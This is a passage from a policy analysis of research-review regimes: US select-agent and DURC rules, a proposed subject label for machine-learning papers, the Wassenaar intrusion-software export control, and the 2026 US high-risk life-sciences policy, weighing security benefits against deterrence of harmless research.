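Nobody can point to an attack that the rules clearly stopped, which makes their burdens harder to accept. According to Morse, laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and accidental releases between 2004 and 2010, and none of theft. Investigators confirmed only one loss, a sample of the Valley fever fungus that disappeared during one of 3,412 transfers. The FBI concluded that a shipping facility had destroyed it. In 2024, laboratories again reported no thefts, but they did report nine losses. One of these was later found, and the other eight were record-keeping problems.

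This is a good record, but theft was probably rare to begin with. Even if the rules had no effect and thieves took a select agent once every 20 years on average, there would be about a 70% chance of no theft in any seven-year period. Without knowing how often people would have tried to steal agents, we can infer little from the absence of thefts about how many the rules prevented.

Listing has some more definite benefits. Harris could not repeat his order today, because the buyer must be registered and the supplier needs government approval for each transfer. Prosecutors can charge someone with illegally possessing an agent without proving a plan to use it. If someone attacked with anthrax again, the FBI would start with a full list of registered laboratories and the people with access, which it did not have in 2001.

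The FBI's records check also keeps some people out. In 2024 it barred 18 people, while the program granted 4,210 approvals. Seven of the 18 were in the country illegally and six had serious criminal convictions. None of the recorded reasons involved terrorism, and no one can tell whether any of the 18 would have done harm. Others may never have applied because they expected to fail.

A records check is much weaker against an insider. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, who had worked at the Army's infectious disease laboratory for 30 years. The ongoing assessments of Tier 1 staff are meant to address this risk, but they were among the duties that researchers interviewed by Berger and colleagues resented most.

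The list protects against some agents much more than others. Smallpox no longer exists in nature, so controlling the remaining samples blocks the most obvious route to it. Many other select agents live in American soil or animals, and someone with moderate training could isolate them without access to a registered laboratory. Synthetic DNA is another route. The list covers genetic material that can produce an infectious virus, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026) points out that it applies only to whole genomes, so shorter dangerous sequences are not covered.

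Listing may also have improved safety. The Federal Select Agent Program reports no deaths among laboratory workers, and no illness among the general public, from work with select agents in regulated laboratories since 2003. Laboratories reported 273 accidental releases in 2024, none of which made anyone ill. There are no equivalent figures from before the rules for comparison.

In one survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate select agents, and they rated the FBI check as the most effective part of the rules. Many also worried that they would break a rule by accident and damage their careers.

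## Would review alone, without laboratory rules, put researchers off?

Many of the burdens that drove scientists away from select agents, such as having to keep them behind three locked doors, have no counterpart in machine learning. But review could bring paperwork, delays and an unwelcome label in any field, and the US policies on DURC give some idea of the effect of those burdens alone.

### Which costs carry over

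Berger and colleagues found that the cost of physical security was a major factor in many institutions' decisions to close their select-agent programmes. Keeping the security equipment running cost about as much as installing it. Vetting staff was another obstacle. One veterinary laboratory decided not to register partly because it often hired the spouses of foreign students as technicians.

These costs exist because someone can steal or spill a pathogen. A machine learning paper needs no freezer, inventory or transfer permit. AI companies do guard the files of their most powerful models, but they would do so even if nobody reviewed their papers. Anthrax papers per dollar fell steeply after 2002, but some of that money went on physical security, so the fall is a poor guide to what a domain trigger would do.

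Review alone would still involve paperwork, though probably much less than select-agent laboratories must keep, because most of their records concern laboratory precautions. A machine learning author might fill in a form about misuse and answer a reviewer's questions. The scientist who left SARS research mainly to avoid administrative work faced far more of it than that.

Delay would put researchers off almost as much under review alone as it does under laboratory rules, but fear of penalties would depend on who runs the review. Some select-agent researchers gave up their work, or moved their experiments to unlisted pathogens, because they could be fined for paperwork mistakes. A conference can do little worse than reject a paper, but an employer could dismiss someone for bypassing a review, and a legislature could add fines.

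Review can also put researchers off because of stigma. Staff who ran DURC programmes told Berger and colleagues about scientists who took offence when a committee considered their work as possible DURC. Others resented having to defend the value of their research, even after staff had assured them that the process would not be hostile. A few avoided experiments with listed agents so that they would not face review. A "bio" label might carry less stigma than a narrower trigger because it would apply to thousands of papers, including ones about wheat.

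### Botulinum toxin in tiny amounts

Botulinum toxin provides the closest thing to a test of review alone. Laboratories with less than a milligram of it were exempt from the select-agent rules, which required locks and FBI checks, but the DURC policies still required review of their work.

Some institutions had voluntarily set up programmes to track these exempt amounts. Berger and colleagues report that at two universities, 5 of 10 and 9 of 10 investigators withdrew from the programmes because of the DURC policies. The investigators who withdrew looked for substitute substances for their experiments, and changed the research if they couldn't find a suitable one.

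Some of the researchers could easily replace the toxin because they were not studying it. Botulinum toxin stops nerve cells from releasing signalling chemicals, so a scientist can use a trace of it to switch signalling off and see what changes. Someone studying how pain travels along nerves may need to stop the signal but may not care what stops it, whereas someone developing an antidote to botulism has to work with the toxin itself. Most of those who withdrew would probably have passed the review, since using the toxin as a tool would seldom produce any of the seven effects listed in the policies.

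Safety staff at the two universities thought another reason might be that these scientists were less used to biosecurity rules than select-agent researchers were. If the staff were right, machine learning researchers might react at least as strongly, because few have dealt with such rules.

A machine learning researcher with a new training method might test it on protein sequences because the data are plentiful, but could use text or images instead if a "bio" label meant hazard review. A computational virologist can't switch so easily, so review might mostly put off people for whom biology was one option among several. Few of their biology papers would have been hazardous, but some would have given biologists better tools.

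Two universities are very weak evidence of how common this is. Together, 14 of the 20 investigators withdrew, and even a random sample of that size would leave the true share anywhere from about half to 85%. Berger and colleagues instead chose them to illustrate the group in which the effect was most pronounced, and they give no figures for institutions where everybody stayed. They also don't say how many investigators would have left such a programme in an ordinary year, or how many of the 14 had to change their research because they found no substitute.

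DURC review also came before the experiment, when plans were easy to change. A machine learning author would face review after a year's work, with the paper already finished, and few people would abandon it to avoid a two-week wait. If review did put authors off, it would be more likely to affect their choice of next project.

The toxin case does establish that review can be enough to make some scientists change what they work on, even without laboratory rules.

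### What AI researchers have said and done

No survey or interview study seems to have asked machine learning researchers whether they dropped, altered or avoided a project because of a hazard review. Nobody is known to require review based on a "bio" or "cyber" label, so there is no direct evidence of how researchers would respond to such a rule. The available evidence concerns researchers' opinions, milder requirements, and company reviews with other purposes.

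Many machine learning researchers support review in principle. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 59% agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review. But the question described a strong norm of serious discussion about the ethics of publishing, which is milder than a review that can hold a paper back. Only 17% of the researchers contacted took part, and the survey was done in 2019, when AI was far less capable. Researchers can also favour review for the field and still avoid it themselves.

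In the same survey, 84% of respondents thought authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. A reviewer who asked authors to hold back a model would probably meet less resistance than one who held back the paper.

In 2020 NeurIPS required a statement of broader impact with every submission. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, 37 of whom had submitted papers. The vast majority of the 37 had spent less than two hours on the statement. Some called it a "bureaucratic constraint", and one wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others said it had made them think. Abuhamad and Rheault do not report whether anyone dropped a paper. According to *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), NeurIPS soon stopped requiring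 a separate statement, after authors had asked for more guidance.

A review at Stanford University had more power and was better received. An AI institute there released grants only after a faculty panel had reviewed each project's risks to society. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, report that the panel handled 41 proposals in its first year and that dual use was among the problems it raised most often. In surveys and interviews afterwards, 58% of researchers said the review had influenced their project's design, and all the researchers were willing to go through it again.

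That result is encouraging, but researchers put off by the review might never have applied, and those who did apply had a good reason to cooperate because they wanted the grant. The panel also tried to help applicants fix problems, whereas some scientists felt that DURC committees had put them on the defensive.

NeurIPS and Stanford applied their rules to every subject within machine learning, so a researcher could not avoid the impact statement by moving from proteins to images. When only certain domains trigger review, changing subject is the easiest way to avoid it, so researchers may not behave as well as they did under a universal rule.

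Since 2025, staff at several AI companies have complained that publishing has become harder. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) relays a Financial Times report based on accounts from seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists. They described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, meant to protect the company's lead over competitors.

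Huang and Weinberg report in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* that Meta added a review for its fundamental research laboratory, FAIR, and that some members resented it. Some employees thought it limited their scientific freedom, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. LeCun, Meta's top AI researcher, considered stepping down, though partly because of someone else's appointment. A Meta spokesperson denied that the company had prevented anyone from publishing, according to heise's *FAIR*.

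At OpenAI, the dispute was over economics research. Wired reported that the company had become more guarded about findings such as how many jobs AI might replace, and that at least two employees had quit over it, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research, also said when he left in 2024 that it had become hard to publish on everything he cared about.

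These reports make it likely that some researchers resent publication review and that a few leave because of it. They rest on small numbers of mostly anonymous people, and none includes a count of abandoned papers. Researchers may also accept a delay more easily from someone worried about poisoners than from someone protecting a product.

Not every departure is evidence of a chilling effect, either. DeepMind lost several prominent scientists in the summer of 2026, including John Jumper, who helped invent AlphaFold. The current and former employees who spoke to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, blamed rivals' offers, frustration at falling behind, burnout and the chance to get rich at companies about to go public. The reasons they gave did not include publication rules.

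Fear of punishment can silence people even if nobody is ever punished. Some DeepMind staff have objected to contract clauses, unrelated to hazard review, that forbid them to criticise the company. Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026) reports that one told the Washington Post the clause was meant to intimidate people even if it was unenforceable. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google says it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires.

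*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) cites a news report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying the social network X for fear that Elon Musk might sue them. The paper calls for legal and technical protection for outsiders who test AI systems. A hazard review could similarly promise not to punish authors who submit a paper honestly but misjudge its hazard.

### Ways around a label

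An author who wanted to avoid a domain trigger could reword the paper, publish it elsewhere, move to an organisation without a review, or pick another subject.

The easiest way for researchers to avoid review would be to reword their papers. An abstract about designing proteins that bind to human cells could become one about generating sequences under constraints. If reviewers sorted papers by title and abstract, they would miss the reworded paper, but a malicious reader who found it would still get the whole method. This would defeat the purpose of review if the paper were hazardous. Rewording a harmless paper would do only minor damage, mainly because biologists who could use the method might never find it. Rewording would be less likely to work if software screened the full text.

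Review also fails if authors publish a hazardous paper elsewhere. When only a conference requires review, they can post their work online or send it to another conference, as many did after ethics flags at ICLR. A rule for journals and conferences would also miss a lot of corporate work. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) points out that companies have no established equivalent of academic publication. Defensive research loses little when authors publish elsewhere, because other defenders can still read the papers.

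Moving to another employer is harder, but it happens. Tom Cunningham, one of the researchers who left OpenAI in the dispute over economic findings, went to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. If researchers left over a hazard review, the company could lose the people who understood the hazards, and their later work might get no review. The researchers might also gain less freedom than they hoped. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, citing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

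When review leads researchers to change subject, defensive research suffers most. Suppose a student who would have built a malware detector works on film recommendations instead. The student has not evaded review, and the reviewers have one fewer paper to read, but defenders have lost a tool. Conference review does not affect criminals, so they carry on as before.

Researchers whose careers depend on a hazardous subject would probably look for a way around the review, while those with a passing interest would be more likely to leave the subject. A domain trigger could then drive out harmless papers faster than hazardous ones, which would lower its precision further. The toxin users fit the prediction that people with a passing interest leave, but nobody has tested whether committed researchers would evade review.

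### When putting people off is the aim

Supporters of review can reply that it ought to put some people off. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* argues that researchers have an ethical duty to avoid certain work, because the damage may be impossible to repair once dangerous knowledge spreads. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that unconditional openness may no longer be viable where biological risks favour the attacker, and suggests giving trusted institutions monitored access to sensitive systems instead. On this view, if a group gives up on a toxin generator because it expects trouble from reviewers, the policy has worked, and it has also stopped a paper that a tired reviewer might have missed.

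This is a good argument for deterring hazardous projects, but a subject label also deters harmless ones. In the invented example, the "bio" label covered 1,000 papers, five of them hazardous. If the label put off a tenth of researchers, whether or not their work was hazardous, about 100 papers would be lost, of which an average of 0.5 would have been hazardous. Even if researchers with hazardous projects were five times as likely to give up, the field would lose about 40 harmless papers for each hazardous one.

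Deterrence also had a benefit in the toxin case that it would usually lack in machine learning. A scientist who replaced the toxin with an equally good substance lost little and left one less supply of poison to steal. Deterring someone from writing a paper on the wheat genome makes nobody safer. Fewer vials of toxin may have been welcome, but the government had said that the DURC label did not generally mean scientists should abandon their work, so by that standard the withdrawals were unintended.

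To tell intended from unintended deterrence, whoever sets up a review should write down beforehand which work they want less of. Otherwise they can call any decline a success. They could track the number of papers in each subject. If papers on toxin design fell while papers on crop genomes held steady, the review would be deterring roughly the work they intended. If both fell, and similar subjects without the label did not, the label would be deterring harmless research too. Introducing the review at some conferences before others would help to separate its effect from changes in which subjects are popular.

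Nobody could tell from paper counts which projects researchers had dropped. Investigators would have to ask researchers confidentially what they had dropped and why, then mix summaries of those projects with summaries of papers that went to review. Specialists could then rate every summary for hazard without knowing which projects had been dropped. If the dropped projects were no more hazardous than the others, the review would be discouraging work more or less regardless of hazard. Investigators should also ask researchers in unlabelled subjects the same questions for comparison, because people abandon projects all the time.

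A review office could also offer a quick ruling on a one-paragraph plan before the work began. If researchers went ahead once they heard that their plan was fine, then the expected hassle of review, rather than any danger in the work, had been holding them back.

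## What happened when governments used broad definitions instead of lists?

A list of named items misses anything nobody thought to add, so governments sometimes describe the danger in general terms instead. In 2013 a group of countries agreed to control exports of hacking tools, defined by what the software does. In 2026 the United States replaced the pathogen lists it used for dual-use research with a description of dangerous experiments. Both definitions covered ordinary research as well as the work that worried officials, although computer security researchers eventually won exemptions.

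### A definition meant for spyware

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries on which weapons and dual-use goods should need an export licence. Members agree on changes to a shared list every December, and each country then writes its own rules. In 2013 they added "intrusion software". According to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements*, they meant this to cover the spyware that companies sell to governments. Threatpost, a security news site, names two sellers, Gamma International and Hacking Team, and reports that governments under sanctions were among those using such tools to monitor people.

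The definition had two conditions, and software had to meet both:

1. Someone designed or modified the software to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protective measures, such as a sandbox that keeps a program away from the rest of the computer.
2. The software takes or changes data, or makes another program carry out instructions from outside.

Spyware meets both conditions, but so does an exploit that a security tester writes to show that a flaw is serious. In the earlier photo app example, a tester might use the overlong caption to get past the phone's memory protection and open a harmless calculator. This exploit defeats a protective measure and makes the app follow outside instructions. The definition applied whether or not the phone's owner had agreed to the test.

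The control covered products for creating, delivering, operating or communicating with intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. It also covered the "technology" for developing such software, which in export law includes know-how. The control could therefore apply to common defensive products that companies use to test their own networks, because those products create and deliver exploits. It could also apply to the private reporting of flaws, because a researcher who explains to a foreign software maker how an exploit works is passing on know-how.

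Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, argue that the definition was even broader and could apply to firewalls and antivirus programs, since these also extract data. That seems to go too far, because a firewall is a monitoring tool and isn't designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools. It is less clear whether the definition covers their other examples, automatic vulnerability scanners and software that searches for crashes.

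They also point out that the definition misses some attacks. Many flaws are mistakes in a program's logic, and an attacker can exploit them without making the program run outside instructions. For example, someone who reads other customers' bills by changing a number in a web address may need no special software. China, Israel and Brazil were also not members of the arrangement in 2019, so a government that could not buy spyware from a member country might have found a seller elsewhere.

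### The American draft

In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office, proposed rules to put the agreement into effect. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would have required a licence to export the controlled items to any country except Canada. The bureau said these included network penetration testing tools, which companies use to find weaknesses in their own systems by attacking them. They also included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers".

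The bureau planned to deny licences by default for anything that had or supported zero-day exploits. These exploits use flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, which are the flaws it most needs to hear about. Applicants might also have had to hand over source code. The usual licence exemptions would not have applied, except for some exports to or for the US government.

The bureau admitted that it did not know what effect the rule would have. It estimated that the standard application form took 58 minutes to complete, and it expected to issue broad licences that would lighten the burden. It also asked the public whether the rule would hurt legitimate vulnerability research.

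The draft rule drew almost 300 comments. According to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), commenters mainly complained that the control covered more than its drafters intended, that it would require licences for a lot of legitimate security work, and that the part on technology could cripple research. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, wrote that the rule would directly affect his work and that the bureau's attempts to clarify it had not helped. EFF, an American digital rights group, objected that the draft went further than both the Wassenaar text and the rules the European Union had introduced that January.

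The rule would have burdened most of these people, and they were predicting its effects rather than reporting them. Human rights groups, some of which had pushed for the control in 2013, were more sympathetic to it. But even Privacy International, which campaigns against government surveillance, said the draft lacked strong and clear protection for research. The government largely accepted the criticism. It dropped the draft that summer and later went back to the other Wassenaar countries to renegotiate the text.

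The same draft contained a much narrower control, on equipment for monitoring internet traffic. A product needed a licence only if it did all five of these things: analyse the content of traffic on a network as large as a national one, extract selected parts, index them, search them by personal details such as a name or email address, and map a person's contacts. Equipment for marketing or for checking network quality was exempt. This control drew far fewer comments than the one on intrusion software, perhaps partly because few companies make such equipment, while thousands of people write exploits. Still, the five-part test excluded most ordinary network tools, whereas software met the second half of the intrusion software definition if it had either of two very common functions.

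### Did anyone stop doing research?

The clearest case involves Pwn2Own, a hacking contest where researchers break into popular products in front of an audience. The Zero Day Initiative, then owned by HP, bought every flaw they demonstrated and immediately told the product's maker.

HP sponsored the March 2015 contest in Vancouver. Before it began, the organisers warned entrants that exploits were controlled items and told them to consult lawyers, according to Help Net Security's *Pwn2Own 2015*. SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement* reports that HP withdrew from the mobile phone contest in Tokyo that November. HP said it was too complex to get import and export licences in real time. An HP manager told Threatpost that the company could see no easy way to pass on the flaws during the contest without breaking the rules. HP reportedly spent over $1 million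 on legal advice about Wassenaar, but the manager would not confirm the figure.

In *PWN2OWN Mobile first casualty of Wassenaar, CFP extended to Friday September 4*, Ruiu (2015) called this the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording. He organised the contest and went ahead without HP. He looked for others to put up prize money and planned to hand the flaws to the makers' representatives in Japan, so that nobody would have to send them abroad.

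HP's withdrawal is good evidence that a broad definition can drive away a large, well-advised company whose work is defensive. It is weaker evidence that research was lost, because researchers could still find flaws and report them. Differences in national rules also contributed, since HP took part in Canada under the same international definition, and both Ruiu and the HP manager found Canada's rules much clearer than Japan's.

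The withdrawal did not last. Gorenc (2017) announced in *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 Returns to Tokyo* that the Zero Day Initiative would run the contest in Tokyo in November 2017, with more than $500,000 in prizes. The contest was scheduled for a month before the Wassenaar countries published their revised text, so the organisers had evidently found a way to operate under the old one.

Nobody seems to have counted the projects that researchers abandoned because of the control, even in the European Union, where it was in force for years. If the losses had been large, there would probably be more evidence of them than one sponsor's withdrawal. But there would be no record of small losses, such as a student deciding not to email an exploit to a colleague abroad.

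### How the control became narrower

The December 2017 revision kept the definition of intrusion software but changed the control to cover "command and control" products, a term that fits spyware operators' systems better than it fits testers' tools. The technology control no longer covered information that people exchange to report a flaw or respond to an attack. The revision also exempted products that only deliver ordinary software updates.

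Ruohonen and Kimppa write that the American negotiators had wanted to remove the concept of intrusion software altogether. They think the exemptions still leave room for doubt. A researcher who sends an exploit to the company that must fix the flaw is clearly reporting it, but the exemption may not apply if the researcher sends the same exploit to a colleague abroad who wants to study the technique.

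The United States published its new rule in October 2021, with an exception that lets people send these items to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception is narrower for government buyers in many countries, and for private buyers in a smaller group of countries. It never applies if the sender knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without the owner's permission. The rule took effect on 7 March 2022, and the government issued a final version that May, according to Mondaq's *BIS Revises Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Used for Malicious Cyber Activity*. That version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2022), adjusted the exception again in response to comments.

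American researchers got a rule they could accept more than eight years after the international agreement. Most of the improvement came from considering who would receive a tool and how they would use it, because attackers' and defenders' tools are too similar to separate by function.

A hazard reviewer cannot easily copy that solution. An exporter knows the customer's name, but anyone can read a published paper. The reviewer could ask about recipients only if the authors were willing to share the dangerous part privately with people they had checked.

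US export rules also exempt published software and technology. The 2015 draft therefore gave researchers a strange incentive to publish flaws, because they might have needed a licence to tell one foreign company about a flaw but not to publish it for everyone, including criminals. A "cyber" label for papers would put the burden on publication instead. That makes more sense if the aim is to keep dangerous methods from spreading, but it means the security industry's experience with export control is weak evidence of how authors would react to a delay in publishing.

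### From a list of pathogens to a description of danger

The term "gain of function" caused similar trouble in pathogen research. Virologists use it for a broad range of experiments, many of them low-risk. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), changing policies delayed or discouraged even lower-risk studies of influenza and coronaviruses before the COVID-19 pandemic. This is based on scientists' own accounts, which don't show how many studies were lost.

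In May 2024, the White House announced a policy meant to cover more dangerous work without relying on the term "gain of function", which was somewhat vague, as the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health explains. The policy called the riskiest category "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" instead. The Dispatch's *New U.S. Rules for Dangerous Pathogen Research, Explained* reports that critics thought proposals from 2023 were too restrictive because they would have covered even research on the common cold.

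Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who has long called for tighter oversight, and several co-authors supported the 2024 policy. They thought the existing restrictions were insufficient and that the new policy would set concrete rules for when scientists could do high-risk work. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that institutions with any federal life sciences funding were supposed to apply similar oversight to their privately funded research.

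The 2024 policy encouraged institutions to monitor computational models that could directly help someone design a dangerous pathogen or toxin, but it did not require them to review in silico research.

### The 2025 order and the suspended projects

The policy was due to take effect in May 2025. That month the president signed an executive order that called for a replacement and suspended federally funded research that might be dangerous gain-of-function research, at least until the replacement was ready.

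Some researchers welcomed the order, but several experts told *Science* magazine that its wording was vague and too broad. They feared it could curtail low-risk pathogen studies with high potential benefits, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Lipsitch again expressed cautious support.

NIH issued notices that May and June telling its researchers how to comply. It then reportedly suspended about 40 projects, roughly half of them on tuberculosis.

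A definition based on outcomes could cover tuberculosis research. The bacterium spreads through the air, kills many people, and is hard to treat when it resists the usual drugs. To find out how a drug works, scientists commonly expose the bacteria to it and look for mutations in the survivors. This produces drug-resistant bacteria, one of the outcomes that officials worry about. The same experiments help doctors recognise resistant infections and chemists design replacement drugs.

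Tuberculosis is not on the select-agent list, and the earlier DURC policies covered only 15 listed agents, so neither would have stopped this work. It is harder to say whether the suspensions were mistakes. A resistant strain of an airborne disease would be dangerous if it escaped, and the number of suspended projects isn't enough to tell how many would have produced one. But when officials had to apply a broad description quickly, a large share of the projects they suspended concerned a common disease rather than an exotic pathogen.

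### What the 2026 policy covers

The replacement policy, dated 20 July 2026, came out eight days later. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes it as a move from a limited list of regulated pathogens to an approach based on the consequences of research.

The seven outcomes in the US government's 2026 policy closely follow the seven effects in the DURC policies, such as making an agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or changing which hosts it infects. The biggest change is to the definition of "agent", which now includes any microorganism or infectious material, or any component of one, that can harm a living organism, spoil food or damage equipment. This definition covers bread mould. If read literally, it also covers the phages that researchers designed with Evo, because they kill bacteria, and work to make a phage infect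 more strains would change which hosts it infects.

To exclude cases like these, the definition also requires that the research be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that the health system can't handle, or large trade losses for farmers. The harm could come from published knowledge (an information hazard) as well as from an escaped germ. With no list of agents to narrow the definition, this condition has to exclude nearly all the harmless work, and people could easily disagree about what meets it.

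The policy then divides research by how likely the outcome is, and adds separate rules for work abroad:

| Research | Test | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function | Seeks or achieves one of the seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so | Prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function | Could potentially result in one of the seven outcomes | Allowed only after outside review |
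| Involving an entity of concern | Takes place in a country of concern, or elsewhere abroad under an institution or person of concern | Prohibited |
| Other risky international research | Could reasonably pose a threat, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after a risk assessment |

Research can therefore fall into the looser class even if nobody intends a dangerous result. The policy counts a result only if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. But the policy gives no figure for where a non-trivial chance becomes a substantial one, and that line separates work the government may fund from work it will not. A project with a 5% chance of producing a more transmissible virus could fall on either side of that line.

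The text is also unclear about what outside review can approve. The main table lists potential dangerous gain-of-function research as permissible after review. But under the text's definition, the plan that scientists must submit is not a plan for allowing such research. Presumably the government wants them to redesign the experiment until the risk is gone, but a scientist could reasonably read the definition as a ban.

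### A check for everyone in biology

The first step of the new system works much like a "bio" label. Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must evaluate all their proposed and ongoing life sciences research against these definitions, whoever funds it. Life sciences research covers every discipline and method of biology, including genomics and bioinformatics. Even a scientist who studies wheat roots must assess whether the work meets the definitions and confirm the answer in writing before applying for a federal grant.

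Answering should take little time. If a university has 2,000 biology projects and each lead scientist spends half an hour on the check, the total is 1,000 hours, but few scientists would notice their share. No committee has to read all 2,000 projects. The drawback is that the lead scientists want their projects to go ahead and may know little about misuse.

A scientist who thinks a project might meet either definition has much more to do. The scientist and a review committee of at least five people write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the project, the scientist and committee must then prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. These go to a single national review body, which should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable. It can move faster in a declared health or agricultural emergency, or when the research is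 critical to national security. The 90 days start when the body has the documents, so the total delay will be longer.

The review body may also audit up to 25% of negative declarations each year, chosen at random. Suppose scientists make 40,000 such declarations a year, 40 of them wrong. A 25% audit would cover 10,000 declarations, including about 10 of the wrong ones. At an hour per declaration, the audit would take one person about six years of full-time work.

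That is expensive, but it would give officials an estimate of what the trigger misses, which reviewers of flagged papers never get. If the auditors recognised all 10, they could estimate the total at about 40, although the true number could be anywhere from roughly 20 to 70. The review body must also report publicly each year on its recommendations. If those reports include how many projects it reviewed and how many it judged dangerous, readers will be able to calculate the precision of an outcome-based trigger.

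Researchers or institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The government can treat a researcher's violation as the institution's own. Anyone who gets an unexpected dangerous result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Scientists can lose funding for failing to recognise and report such a result, as well as for lying deliberately.

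A scientist who is unsure whether to declare a project faces months of delay and perhaps a refusal if they do, and could lose access to grants for five years if they don't. Some will send harmless projects to the review body to be safe, and others will choose experiments that raise no question. Both reactions would make the policy affect more harmless research than its wording suggests, though the system is too new for anyone to have measured them.

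### The case for the policy and against it

The government argues that some experiments are too dangerous to do at all, no matter what scientists might learn from them. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a statement by the agency's director, praises the policy as the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. HHS's *Trump Administration Releases New Government-Wide Policy to End Dangerous High-Risk Research* (2026) describes the policy as combining a ban with stronger oversight. The policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products, and in principle scientists can weigh a project's contribution to new treatments against its risks.

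Abandoning the list also makes practical sense because AI tools may produce organisms that have no name to list. An outcome-based definition covers these organisms as soon as someone recognises the danger.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports oversight in general but objects to how this policy is written. It calls the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous, and warns that broad definitions and high penalties will end up banning "swaths of research" that the country needs to prepare for outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, thought the policy was a step towards holding other countries to American standards. But he would rather the government paid for safer facilities and training than risk prohibiting research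 on how to detect, prevent and treat disease. Other specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) also feared that the restrictions would weaken preparedness.

The society represents many of the scientists whose grants are at stake, so its objection is unsurprising. But its complaint about ambiguity is well founded, because the policy leaves the boundary between its two main classes to judgement. The prediction that whole areas of research will stop is less certain, because much depends on how agencies interpret "significant negative societal consequences". Most tuberculosis projects could go ahead with small changes if agencies interpret the phrase narrowly, but the review body will have many projects to review if they interpret it as broadly as the suspensions of 2025 suggest they might.

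### Waiting for the guidance

The policy gave agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions. Another passage gave departments 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue their own guidance. In a July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH told researchers that it was working with the rest of the government on implementation. By early December, agencies seemed not to have published any guidance explaining how to apply the definitions, though they may have sent instructions directly to institutions.

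In a separate project, NIH published a draft biosafety policy in August and took comments on it until 19 October. According to NIH (2026), the draft would extend the agency's existing rules on genetic engineering to all biohazards while reducing the paperwork for low-risk research.

The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have issued the missing guidance and set up the review system. A laboratory that had to stop a tuberculosis experiment in the summer of 2025 may therefore have waited well over a year without a final decision on whether the experiment was dangerous. The definition was broad enough to stop the work without anyone having to conclude that it was dangerous, and the process for releasing harmless projects came later.

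### What the computational exemption means for machine learning

The 2026 policy prohibits purely computational research only if an entity of concern is involved, so a group can use federal money to train a model that writes viral genomes and can publish the results.

Even when the research isn't prohibited, a computational biologist at a federally funded university probably still has to evaluate each project and sign the declaration, because life sciences research includes bioinformatics. That should usually be simple, since the two gain-of-function definitions apply to research "with a biological agent", and a project that consists of data and code has none. An AI company that receives no federal life sciences money doesn't have to do this, though the government strongly encourages equivalent oversight for anyone doing the kinds of research the policy describes.

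So the policy would put very few machine learning papers through review. That doesn't mean officials consider computational work safe. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, and the government could extend the rules later. For now, a "bio" label would send thousands of papers a year to a review that the government doesn't require, even under its broad definition.

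The exception for entities of concern has little to do with how hazardous a paper is. A federally funded American group could not work on wheat genomes with a foreign institution of concern, but it could work alone to develop a model that designs viruses. If it then released that model openly, the foreign institution could download it.

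## How often do AI companies' biology and cyber filters stop legitimate work?

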